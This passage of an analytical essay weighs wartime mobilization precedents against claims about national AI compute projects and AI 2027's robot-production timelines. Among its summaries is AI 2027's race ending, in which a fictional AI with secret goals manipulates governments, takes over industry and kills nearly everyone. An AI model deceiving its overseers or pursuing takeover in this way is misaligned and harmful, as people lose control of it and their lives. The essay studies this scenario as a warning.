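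The two routes agree because the $230 billion that companies were expected to spend is almost the same as the $244 billion that NASA's share of GDP represents. If the government spent that amount in place of the companies, the country would end up with about as many chips as it would have had anyway. Most of the gain must therefore come from using the chips on one model. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, compared with about two years for the whole project.

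Later data suggest that the merger of AI labs that Aschenbrenner predicted would deliver only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together were using about 6.1 million. A merger would have given the combined lab three and a half times OpenAI's compute. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so this would be a one-time gain equal to about nine months of growth.

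To get the rest of the pool, the government would need chips owned by companies that mostly are not AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

These chips are also already in use. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. Putting every AI chip in the country on one training run for 100 days would mean shutting down chatbots and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Berg and Ho did not discuss who would lose service, although this is the part of the calculation that most resembles wartime conversion.

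### Electricity and the Defense Production Act

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. They assumed the hardest case, in which all of that power had to reach one site, but still thought supplying it was feasible because developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The plants would cost only about $8 billion, leaving plenty of money to pay extra for speed. The government could instead enlarge a site already under construction at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and take power from nearby plants.

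The 7.4 GW estimate is probably much too low. In January 2026 the world's AI chips came to 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that ratio, 27 million would need 18 GW. Newer chips are more efficient, but even at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion site, the total would be about 12 GW. The error may come from the 40% utilization figure, which Berg and Ho also list among their inputs for power. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed in training still draws most of its rated power.

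If the training run needed 12 GW, the gas plants planned for 2027 would not supply enough power. Expanding Homer City to meet that demand would take about 16% of Pennsylvania's generating capacity. Berg and Ho had estimated 6% and thought "locals would barely feel the impact". Splitting the run between sites would help, since Epoch AI counts 20.4 GW of capacity at the 99 AI data centres it tracks.

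Berg and Ho relied on the Defense Production Act for two things. The first was to put the project's orders for generating equipment ahead of everyone else's. This is a normal use of the Act, which officials invoked more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and the Manhattan Project eventually had a similar top rating for its materials. The second was to requisition electricity from existing power plants, but they seem to have been wrong that the Act allows this. The 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Officials can still use the Act to allocate scarce materials and pay companies to expand supply.

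The Act could require Nvidia to fill a government order for chips before one from Microsoft. Because it also covers services, it could perhaps require a cloud company to sell the government computing time before serving other customers. Neither order would produce any more chips. Using the Act to pool all the AI chips of five companies would depend on a very broad reading of it, and the companies would certainly sue. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. Pooling all the chips would therefore probably need a new law or the companies' consent. The Act makes consent easier by giving companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement.

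### War, experiments and prices

Berg and Ho gave several reasons to doubt their result. One was that the crisis that persuaded Congress to pay for a national project might be a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the chips that TSMC makes there. The closest parallel in the Second World War is natural rubber. The United States lost most of its supply when Japan overran Southeast Asia, and had to ration the rest while it built a synthetic rubber industry. In a Taiwan war the government could likewise pool the chips already in the country, but $244 billion a year would buy few new ones.

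More money also cannot easily speed up experiments. Developers normally increase the size of their runs in steps, using trial runs in between to find problems. The project Berg and Ho describe would skip almost three orders of magnitude in about two and a half years. They noted that GPT-4.5 had already taken longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected. OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to market pressure, because a larger run would have taken more time. A government project would not face that pressure, but its trial runs would take as long as a company's.

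Finally, the estimate leaves out how much a huge new buyer would raise chip prices. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 on private demand alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government that spent another $122 billion on chips would lose some of it to higher prices, so the totals in the table are upper limits.

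### Private companies pass the Manhattan Project

When Berg and Ho wrote, 0.8% of GDP still seemed an exceptional national effort. Later that year, Understanding AI (2025) calculated that five big technology companies had already spent slightly more than that in 2024, although their capital spending includes warehouses and foreign data centres. In November, Epoch AI (2025) reported that investment in AI data centres could exceed $300 billion by the end of the year. That would be around 1% of US GDP, and more than either government programme at its peak.

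The $300 billion may not all be one year's spending. At Epoch AI's cost of $29 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 10 GW, about twice the roughly 5 GW that all AI data centres in the United States were then using. If the total includes spending from earlier years, dividing it by one year's GDP repeats the mistake in Tunguz's table.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated more carefully, mainly from government statistics, that AI spending was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. She counted only private investment inside the United States, and treated spending on computers as AI spending only where it exceeded its 2015–2022 trend.

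| What is counted | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.4% |
| NASA's whole budget | 1960s peak | 0.8% |
| Capital spending of five technology companies (Understanding AI) | 2024 | 0.82% |
| Capital spending of the same five (Understanding AI) | Second quarter of 2025 | 1.28% |
| AI investment in the United States (Juniewicz) | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure in the United States (Juniewicz) | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% |
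| AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs forecast) | 2026 | 1.8% |
| AI investment worldwide (Epoch AI) | 2026 | About 3% |

Private companies' spending has passed the Manhattan Project's on all of these measures. By Juniewicz's measure, the strictest, it had only matched NASA's by the spring, but it has risen quickly since then.

No single AI developer has reached the Manhattan Project's share. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Their combined spending would still be well short of $122 billion.

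### The largest training runs of 2026

If training compute grew steadily from Grok 3 to the run that Berg and Ho described, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2026. No known run is close to that. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of this year's models probably used more compute, but the leading companies rarely disclose it.

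The size of data centres roughly limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI now puts the largest, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million in September. Training one model on the entire site for 100 days would take about 10²⁸ FLOP on Berg and Ho's assumptions, a twentieth of what they projected for the end of 2027. A company could go higher by linking several sites. Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, could support a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute followed the ordinary trend, growing fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach a similar 2 to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027.

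However, the chips for a far larger run may already exist. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If growth continued at that pace, the country now has about 37 million H100-equivalents, more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for a year from now. The comparison is inexact because they counted only Nvidia's chips and some of the 37 million are not yet installed. But private investors have largely supplied the amount of hardware that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project. The largest runs are still much smaller than the one they projected because many companies own the chips and use them for different things.

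### What public money could still add

Another $122 billion would raise AI investment in the United States by about a fifth, based on Goldman Sachs' forecast for this year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so it rises by a fifth in about two and a half months. Even $244 billion would buy less than five months of growth, without accounting for any rise in prices. People who cite the Manhattan Project to argue that the United States can afford to build advanced AI are right, but companies have already shown that it can.

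The 0.4% figure is more useful for arguing that the money should go to a single project. A project spending $122 billion a year would have more than twice OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, and the government would not have to take anyone's chips. The money could also pay for work that companies neglect, such as the secure data centres that Harris and Harris proposed, for which $122 billion would be an enormous sum. But the share of GDP shows only that a government could afford these things, so an advocate would still have to explain why it should fund them.

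Public money would matter most if private investors became unwilling to keep funding the buildout. The government could then sustain it, in the role of the wartime Defense Plant Corporation. But 0.4% of GDP would be only a small part of the investment needed. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Their compute growth would then depend more on growth in the world's total, and keeping it at fourfold a year would require world investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. By 2029 it would exceed $4 trillion, or about 13% of today's US GDP, a share that American military spending did not reach until 1942.

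## AI 2027: converting car factories to build robots

Berg and Ho calculated how much compute a wartime share of GDP would buy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) considers how fast an economy run by superintelligences could produce robots. It bases this on the American car companies that switched to making bombers and tanks in the Second World War. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's draft as a story, which they published on 3 April 2025.

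AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent by December. It has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that secretly has goals of its own. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down, builds a safer one whose reasoning people can read, and then resumes racing China. Both endings include an industrial mobilization in 2028, so the wartime analogy is relevant to both.

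### The mobilization of 2028

In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where they relax the ordinary rules on building and business and put an AI in charge of planning. Investors supply trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of their work building factories. The new factories make some consumer goods and some weapons, but mostly the means to build more factories. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

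In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues put American output at about a million cars a month, so a buyer who converted a tenth of the car plants might get 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying and converting plants in February 2028 and can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It expects to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids.

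In this ending, the President also uses emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Berg and Ho imagined a similar pooling of chips, which the companies could probably have blocked in court. In AI 2027, the Act works mainly because nobody resists it. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues have the companies' leaders agree not to sue in return for a place in the merged project.

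### "Except faster"

AI 2027 explains its reasoning for the million robots in a box on doubling times, which begins with the wartime conversion of car factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine "something similar, except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". Converted factories would make robots, which would help build better factories, which would make better robots. This would continue until the robot economy was as large as the human one and had to find its own energy and raw materials.

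The box gives no wartime dates or output figures. In a footnote, the team writes only that conversion in the story goes "about 5x faster", which they consider a reasonable guess. Kokotajlo explained the number in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought the best industrialists were so much better than good ones that nobody could be near the limit of the skill. He reasoned that if Elon Musk builds up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. The team guessed five times.

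This is a reason to expect some speed-up, but it doesn't establish how much. That depends on how much of the wartime delay came from poor management and how much came from work that takes a fixed time however well people manage it. Separating the two requires a case history, which Alexander offered.

### Willow Run

In his blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander called Willow Run the most famous example of fast wartime conversion. The government had asked Ford to build a bomber factory, and three years later the plant was finishing a bomber every hour.

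In January 1941, Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the San Diego plant that made the B-24 bomber. He thought its methods were far too slow and sketched a factory that would build the aircraft on a moving line, like a car. Workers broke ground on farmland west of Detroit that April, eight months before Pearl Harbor. The first complete bomber left the line in September 1942, but Ford had finished only a few dozen by the end of that year. The plant reached one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after construction began.

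About half of those three years therefore came after the plant finished its first bomber, and people joked that the plant should be called "Will It Run". Ford had cut hard steel dies to press the parts, as it would for a car whose design was settled, but the Army kept changing the bomber's design. Housing near the plant was scarce, so many workers drove from Detroit despite petrol and tyre rationing, and many of them quit.

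Alexander and Kokotajlo discussed the bomber example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Alexander called the wartime effort "kind of a comedy of errors" and argued that superintelligences good at logistics would avoid most of the errors. If everything went right, he said, they might be three times faster, which would cut the three years to one. Willow Run's problems with housing and staff turnover support him, because better planners could have foreseen them. The design changes support him less, because many came from what crews learned in combat, and some faults in a new robot will likewise appear only when people put it to work.

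Patel objected that a bomber was a much simpler product than a humanoid robot. Alexander answered that the factories of the time were simpler too. That is a fair reply, but the two differences then roughly cancel out, which gives no extra reason to expect a faster conversion.

Willow Run was also a new building, so it is an odd example of conversion. Alexander told Patel that the bomber effort had converted car factories in about three years, which conflates converting existing factories with building a new one. Some real conversions were quicker. General Motors converted five idle car plants on the East Coast to build naval aircraft early in 1942, and the first fighter flew that August. Mass production took much longer, but the case suggests that Willow Run may make conversion look slower than it was. Willow Run is a better precedent for the special economic zones, where factories go up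 on empty land. Alexander likewise compared the zones to a wartime plant whose builders had to put up housing at the same time.

### How much faster the story needs to be

The speed-up depends on which part of the story a reader measures. The table compares each version with the 36 months Willow Run took.

| Version | Time allowed | Speed-up over Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's blog post and interview | 12 months | 3 times |
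| Race ending, from superintelligence in December 2027 | 12 months | 3 times |
| Footnote to the box | About 7 months (implied) | 5 times |
| Race ending, from the opening of the zones in mid-2028 | About 6 months | 6 times |
| Slowdown ending, from February to mid-2028 | 4–5 months | 7–9 times |

The size of the speedup matters because some of the work has a minimum duration. If a 36-month project is completed three times faster, at most 12 months of it can be work that can't be shortened. At eight times faster, the limit is four and a half months. In that time OpenBrain would have to design the robots, cut the tooling, install it and train the workers. Starting with finished buildings helps a great deal, but the slowdown ending still looks much harder to believe than the race ending.

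Kokotajlo replies to this kind of objection that the wartime figures already include the bottlenecks. People in the 1940s also faced shortages, regulations and shipping delays, and overcame them with time and effort, so he would apply the multiplier to the whole period. His argument works for obstacles that people remove by negotiating, planning or finding another supplier, but not for a casting that needs a week to cool.

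National aircraft output gives a second check. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, by Benjamin Todd, suggested that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years. Todd guessed that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than people had in the past. In a January 2025 comment on the article, Kokotajlo estimated the historical rate from combat aircraft, whose wartime output he thought had grown tenfold in the first one or two years and then doubled every year.

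Total American military aircraft output fits the slow end of his range. It grew roughly tenfold from 1939 to 1941, about doubled in each of the next two years, and grew little after that. If robot production started at 100,000 a year and grew tenfold every two years, it would take a little over four years to reach 12 million a year. If superintelligences made this three to five times faster, it would take 10 to 17 months. A million robots a month by the end of 2028 is therefore at the optimistic end of what is plausible from the wartime record, assuming that the speedup is right and that growth does not slow as it did after 1943.

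Kokotajlo also mentioned Ukraine, a more recent and faster case, where he thought drone production had grown from perhaps a few hundred a year to several million. But most of these drones are small machines that workshops assemble largely from imported parts, so they are not closely comparable to humanoid robots, and even less so to machines that build factories.

### Twelve million robots and the car industry

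A million robots a month is 12 million a year. American plants have lately built a little over 10 million vehicles a year, most of them pickups and SUVs, so the figure of a million cars a month in *AI 2027* is slightly high. The story has the United States making about as many robots as it now makes vehicles, within a year of superintelligence. Alexander told Patel that Tesla alone made about a quarter of that number, but Tesla built about 1.8 million cars in 2024, which is closer to a seventh.

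Comparing the two industries by number of machines is crude, because a humanoid weighs perhaps 60 kilograms and a car nearly two tonnes. By weight, 12 million humanoids would be less than 4% of American vehicle output. This may explain how a tenth of the car plants could produce a million robots a month, when building one robot in place of each car would yield only 100,000.

Conversion looks harder when robots and cars are compared by cost. Forethought, a research organisation whose work on robots the AI 2027 team largely accepts, uses a price of about $100,000 for a humanoid. At that price, twelve million robots a year would cost $1.2 trillion, at least twice the value of the vehicles that American plants now make. Much of that cost is for motors, gears and sensors, which a car plant doesn't make. A converted plant would already have buildings, trained staff and experience of mass production,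 but much of its tooling would have to be new. The price should fall as output rises, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligences would design cheaper robots in any case.

Acquiring the factories is the easiest step. Alexander told Patel that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla, so it could buy their factories. In his blog post, he added that OpenAI could buy out Ford "tomorrow". His comparison was right, since investors had just valued OpenAI at $300 billion, while Ford and General Motors together were worth less than $100 billion.

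Roosevelt relied on public money and a ban on new civilian cars to convert car factories. Buying the factories requires neither, so conversion is easier to imagine in peacetime. However, most of a car's parts come from other companies. The 1942 ban left these suppliers little choice but to convert, while a buyer would have to persuade or pay hundreds of them to do so.

### Where the war drops out of the argument

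Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the wartime conversion, but they use no comparisons from the war to estimate how fast the robot economy would grow.

| Comparison in the box | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The human economy | About 20 years |
| Countries that developed very fast, such as China | Sometimes under 10 years |
| A car factory, measured by its own weight in cars | Under 1 year |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes weeks |
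| Bacteria | Hours |
| An imagined robot "algae" | Half a day |

They had a good reason to change precedents. Aircraft output rose as the new plants filled with workers and machines, then levelled off because bombers can't build more factories. A robot economy is supposed to keep doubling because its main product is more factories and robots. The war is evidence for the first step, in which existing plants switch to a new product, but it offers little evidence about what happens once those plants are full.

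The wartime machine tool industry, which the box does not mention, did resemble the robot economy, because machine tools make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools. American makers raised their shipments from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling them roughly every 13 months. This is close to the doubling time of about a year in *AI 2027*, and human managers achieved it. But shipments fell before the war ended, because the factories had most of the tools they needed. A robot economy would also keep doubling only if people or AIs continued to want more factories.

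The car factory comparison is based on a calculation in a footnote, which uses the Empire State Building to estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor space and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the 4.5-million-square-foot factory would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so on these figures it produces its own weight in less than five months. The actual time would be shorter if the factory weighs less per square foot than a skyscraper, which is likely for a long, low building.

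The arithmetic is right, but it measures how much material passes through an assembly plant. It leaves out the weight of the mills, smelters and chip plants that produced the steel, aluminium, glass and chips in those 1.5 million tons. A self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce those plants too, along with mines and power stations. It would also have to make presses and machine tools, which are harder to build than cars. The doubling time might still be about a year, but the weight of the Shanghai factory is weak evidence for that.

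Plants, insects and bacteria show that physics allows very fast reproduction, but not when anyone could design a machine that reproduces as quickly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he used grass and algae to put an upper bound on the speed. That is a reasonable use, but the AI 2027 scenario seems to depend on a speed close to that bound.

AI 2027 says in the box that economic growth in its story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32, over a few years. If output had been doubling every 20 years, it would then double every seven and a half months, or about triple every year. The American economy grew about 18% a year after inflation from 1941 to 1943, a rate that would double it in a little over four years, and it began the war with millions of unemployed people available to hire.

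If robot production tripled every year from 12 million a year at the end of 2028, it would reach about 40 million a year by early 2030. The world already builds more than twice that many vehicles annually. But in the race ending, the robot economy has filled all the special economic zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, and over the next three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. That would take doubling times of weeks or a few months. The only examples in the box that double that quickly are living things and imaginary ones.

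### The industrial explosion

The box refers readers to a section of an earlier Forethought report, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say they "basically agree with". Seven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) covered the subject at greater length. Its title refers to a rapid rise in physical production, caused by robot factories building more and better robot factories. Forethought called it a rough research note and was less confident in it than in its usual work.

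Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, as Agent-5 does in the zones. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better organisation could triple each firm's output, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold without good robots. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things faster than large ones can.

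The first stage fills a gap in the box, because a tenfold gain from human labour would help explain how the robot factories get built so quickly. But Forethought's factors are generous. It assumes that AI could raise ordinary firms to the level of the best, which are about three times as productive as the average. Some of the best firms are ahead because they have better equipment or a better location, and workers at other firms can't get those from advice through a headset.

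For the second stage, Forethought makes two estimates of how quickly robots would double at first.

1. **From the value of factories.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the essay prints "bn" for both). At that ratio, they could replace their own capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four.

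2. **From the price of a robot.** A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do six times as much, worth $240,000. It could pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years, because the robots would also have to build new factories and building quickly costs more. It then shortens it again, because AI would replace the managers and engineers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

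Both methods give a doubling time of about a year. The first estimate is probably too short, because it counts all manufactured goods, including food and medicines, as factory equipment and leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers rely on. The essay's main text says that doubling would take about a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". If the longer figure is right, the story would have to run several years longer.

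Forethought's historical examples are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which doubled about every two years in peacetime. It draws on wartime conversion only indirectly, through a footnote that relies on Todd's essay for how long it would take to produce millions of humanoids. An argument for a one-year doubling time therefore doesn't need the wartime analogy. The war matters more for the earlier claim that production could reach a million robots a month within a year.

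In other industries, costs have usually halved after total production doubled one to ten times, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate also doubles. It thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The last chapters of the race ending depend on growth that fast, but Forethought reaches its estimate by extending the cost trend across nine orders of magnitude, from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion.

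### Electricity, magnets and time

Electricity supply is a much stronger objection to the later years of the scenario than to the first. Twelve million humanoids drawing 500 watts each, five times as much as a human body, would need 6 GW. The factories would need more, but a country with 1,340 GW of generating capacity, the figure in *AI 2027*, could supply both. If the robot economy grew as large as the human one and used electricity as the American economy does, it would need roughly another 1,340 GW. Building that much capacity would take more than 15 years at the record 86 GW that developers planned to add in 2026.

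Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that the robot factories would make huge quantities of solar panels in advance, and perhaps develop fusion power. Solar panels are the better answer, since China installed more than 270 GW of them in 2024 under human management, although panels produce much less on average than their rated capacity. A superintelligent planner could probably do better. But it would have to order the panel factories long before it needed the power, and the zones' economy spreads across the ocean only about 18 months after the zones open.

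Raw materials raise the same issue. According to a footnote to the box, the robot economy would use human mines at first, while superintelligences found new ones and developed mining robots for the seabed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into particular minerals critics had suggested, and that none came close to changing the story. He could not remember which ones, so his claim is hard to check. It is plausible for bulk metals, since a year's output of humanoids would weigh much less than a year's output of cars.

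Rare-earth magnets are a harder case. They go into the compact motors that move a robot's joints, and China makes about nine-tenths of them. On 4 April 2025, the day after *AI 2027* appeared, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Musk said later that month that the restrictions were affecting Tesla's humanoid robot. Engineers can design motors without these magnets, though the motors are usually larger or heavier, and other countries can build magnet plants, so the shortage would delay an American robot programme but not stop it. In *AI 2027*, however, the first expansion takes only months, and the United States is arming against the country that supplies the magnets.

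Other critics doubt the schedule without naming a particular shortage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that output would lag even if abilities jumped overnight, because workers must build each robot from physical components in factories. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* includes an estimate that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots would take 10 to 20 years. It cites Waymo, whose driverless cars basically work but will take years to replace most taxis.

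This is closer to *AI 2027* than it sounds. At a steady million a month, 100 million robots would take more than eight years, so most of the disagreement is about whether output keeps multiplying after the first year. Patel made a similar guess when Kokotajlo asked him when robots could keep an economy going without people if superintelligence arrived in early 2028. He said perhaps 2040.

Alexander shared some of these doubts. He wrote that he was "skeptical" of the very fast automation but had only vague objections, and he told Patel there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario. He described the pace as Kokotajlo's estimate and found it plausible enough to prepare for. He also credited Todd with most of the calculations behind the robot numbers, so the agreement between Todd's essay and the scenario is not independent confirmation.

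### A warning with a moving date

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and an appendix says that they do not endorse many of the actions in either ending. In the race ending, Agent-5 and its successor need human workers until the factories have produced robots that can maintain the data centres and power plants. In mid-2030, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The slowdown ending turns out better, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it depicted humanity getting lucky and was "not a safe plan".

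Aschenbrenner used the speed of past mobilizations partly to show what America could achieve, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues use it, unusually, to warn how little time people might have once governments start to race. If they overestimate the speed-up, the warning is less urgent, but its main point still holds, because a robot economy that took ten years to become self-sufficient could still leave people without control of it. Recommending the zones would be harder to justify, since the promised output would have to arrive on time.

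Readers can still take a warning about a race as a reason to speed up. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo hoped instead for a deal between the two countries and a slower, more measured transition. According to the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, his team has since published AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence until that year.

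When *AI 2027* came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. They added a note to the page in November 2025 because many readers had missed this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median had been 2028 while the team was writing and had since moved to 2029.

He gave three reasons. The team had improved its forecasting model. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extend. METR had also found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers on large projects they knew well, though the programmers thought the tools were helping. Both findings date from 2025, and METR has measured faster progress since.

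These changes affect when the mobilization would begin, but not the estimate that it would take about a year, because that year starts when superintelligence arrives. A later start would probably make it easier to reach a million robots a month, since ordinary companies would have had more time to build their own robot factories.

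## Writers who draw the opposite lesson from the same history

Kokotajlo and colleagues used the speed of wartime production as a warning. Other writers go further and use the Manhattan Project to argue against any national race to superintelligence. They accept that the comparison fits, but think Aschenbrenner and the commission drew the wrong lesson from it.

### The race with Germany

In 1939 the scientists who pressed for an American bomb had good reason to fear a German one. The German army started a uranium project that September, and Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

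Early in 1942 the German army decided that uranium would not affect the war and gave up most of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*, that he abandoned the effort to build a bomb that autumn, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. A small reactor programme continued, but it never achieved a chain reaction.

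Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that same autumn, so nearly all of the American spending came after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. American officials did not know this. Their best evidence came in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, writes in *Alsos* (1947) that the papers convinced him Germany was not close to having a bomb. The American project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned within weeks, but almost nobody else did.

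The Manhattan Project did not deter Germany from building a bomb, since Speer did not know about the project when he decided against building one. Its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward by an unknown number of years, because $2 billion for an unproven weapon would have been much harder to get from Congress in peacetime.

Roosevelt's decision was not foolish, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was worth great effort to prevent, and he had no access to Speer's files. Officials' failure to reconsider after Strasbourg, when they had the evidence, is harder to defend.

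The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that by 1961 the government had found only four, compared with about forty American ones. Fear of a "missile gap" had already helped speed up the American missile programme. But governments also underestimate their rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take far longer than the four years it took to build an atomic bomb.

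### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign of a race in China's public statements or actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies did much of the lobbying and gain from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

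Their evidence covers only public behaviour, so it could miss a secret decision like Speer's. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Harris and Harris took the opposite view of China, calling it a genuine competitor because it has the engineers, the electricity and, for now, the chips. Those resources show only that China could race. Germany had the physicists and the uranium in 1939, but its government chose to spend its money on other weapons. Anyone claiming that China has an AGI project needs evidence that Beijing has committed chips, power and money to one.

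Such evidence should be easier to get than it was in 1942, because satellites can photograph large data centres and Chinese companies publish many of their models. A supporter of a national effort can still answer that proof may come too late. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are close enough behind that Beijing could quickly turn their work into a state project, and satellites would not detect stolen model weights. These risks are a good reason to protect the weights and watch the data centres, but a weaker reason to start a crash programme, because a Chinese programme of the same size would take years to build and would be visible for most of that time.

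Racing on a mistaken belief is also more dangerous with AI than it was with the bomb. The Germans knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, so it could not provoke them into restarting their own program. American officials, however, announce their AI ambitions in press releases, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it is already racing.

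### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the commission's report, argue that even if the race is real, the reasons for joining it are also reasons to stay out. For the sake of argument, they adopt the assumptions of the race's advocates, including Aschenbrenner, and work out what else follows.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
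2. Governments are rational, know this, and care above all about their own survival.
3. Rivals would therefore see an American project as a mortal threat, and might attack it or steal from it.
4. An AI that could defeat any army would also endanger the country that built it if people lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow the government.
5. Each state is therefore safer if nobody builds superintelligence than if everyone races to build it.

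Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would be too large. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem, because it would stop China from keeping up by stealing, as the Soviet Union did, and leave an attack as its only way to stop the project.

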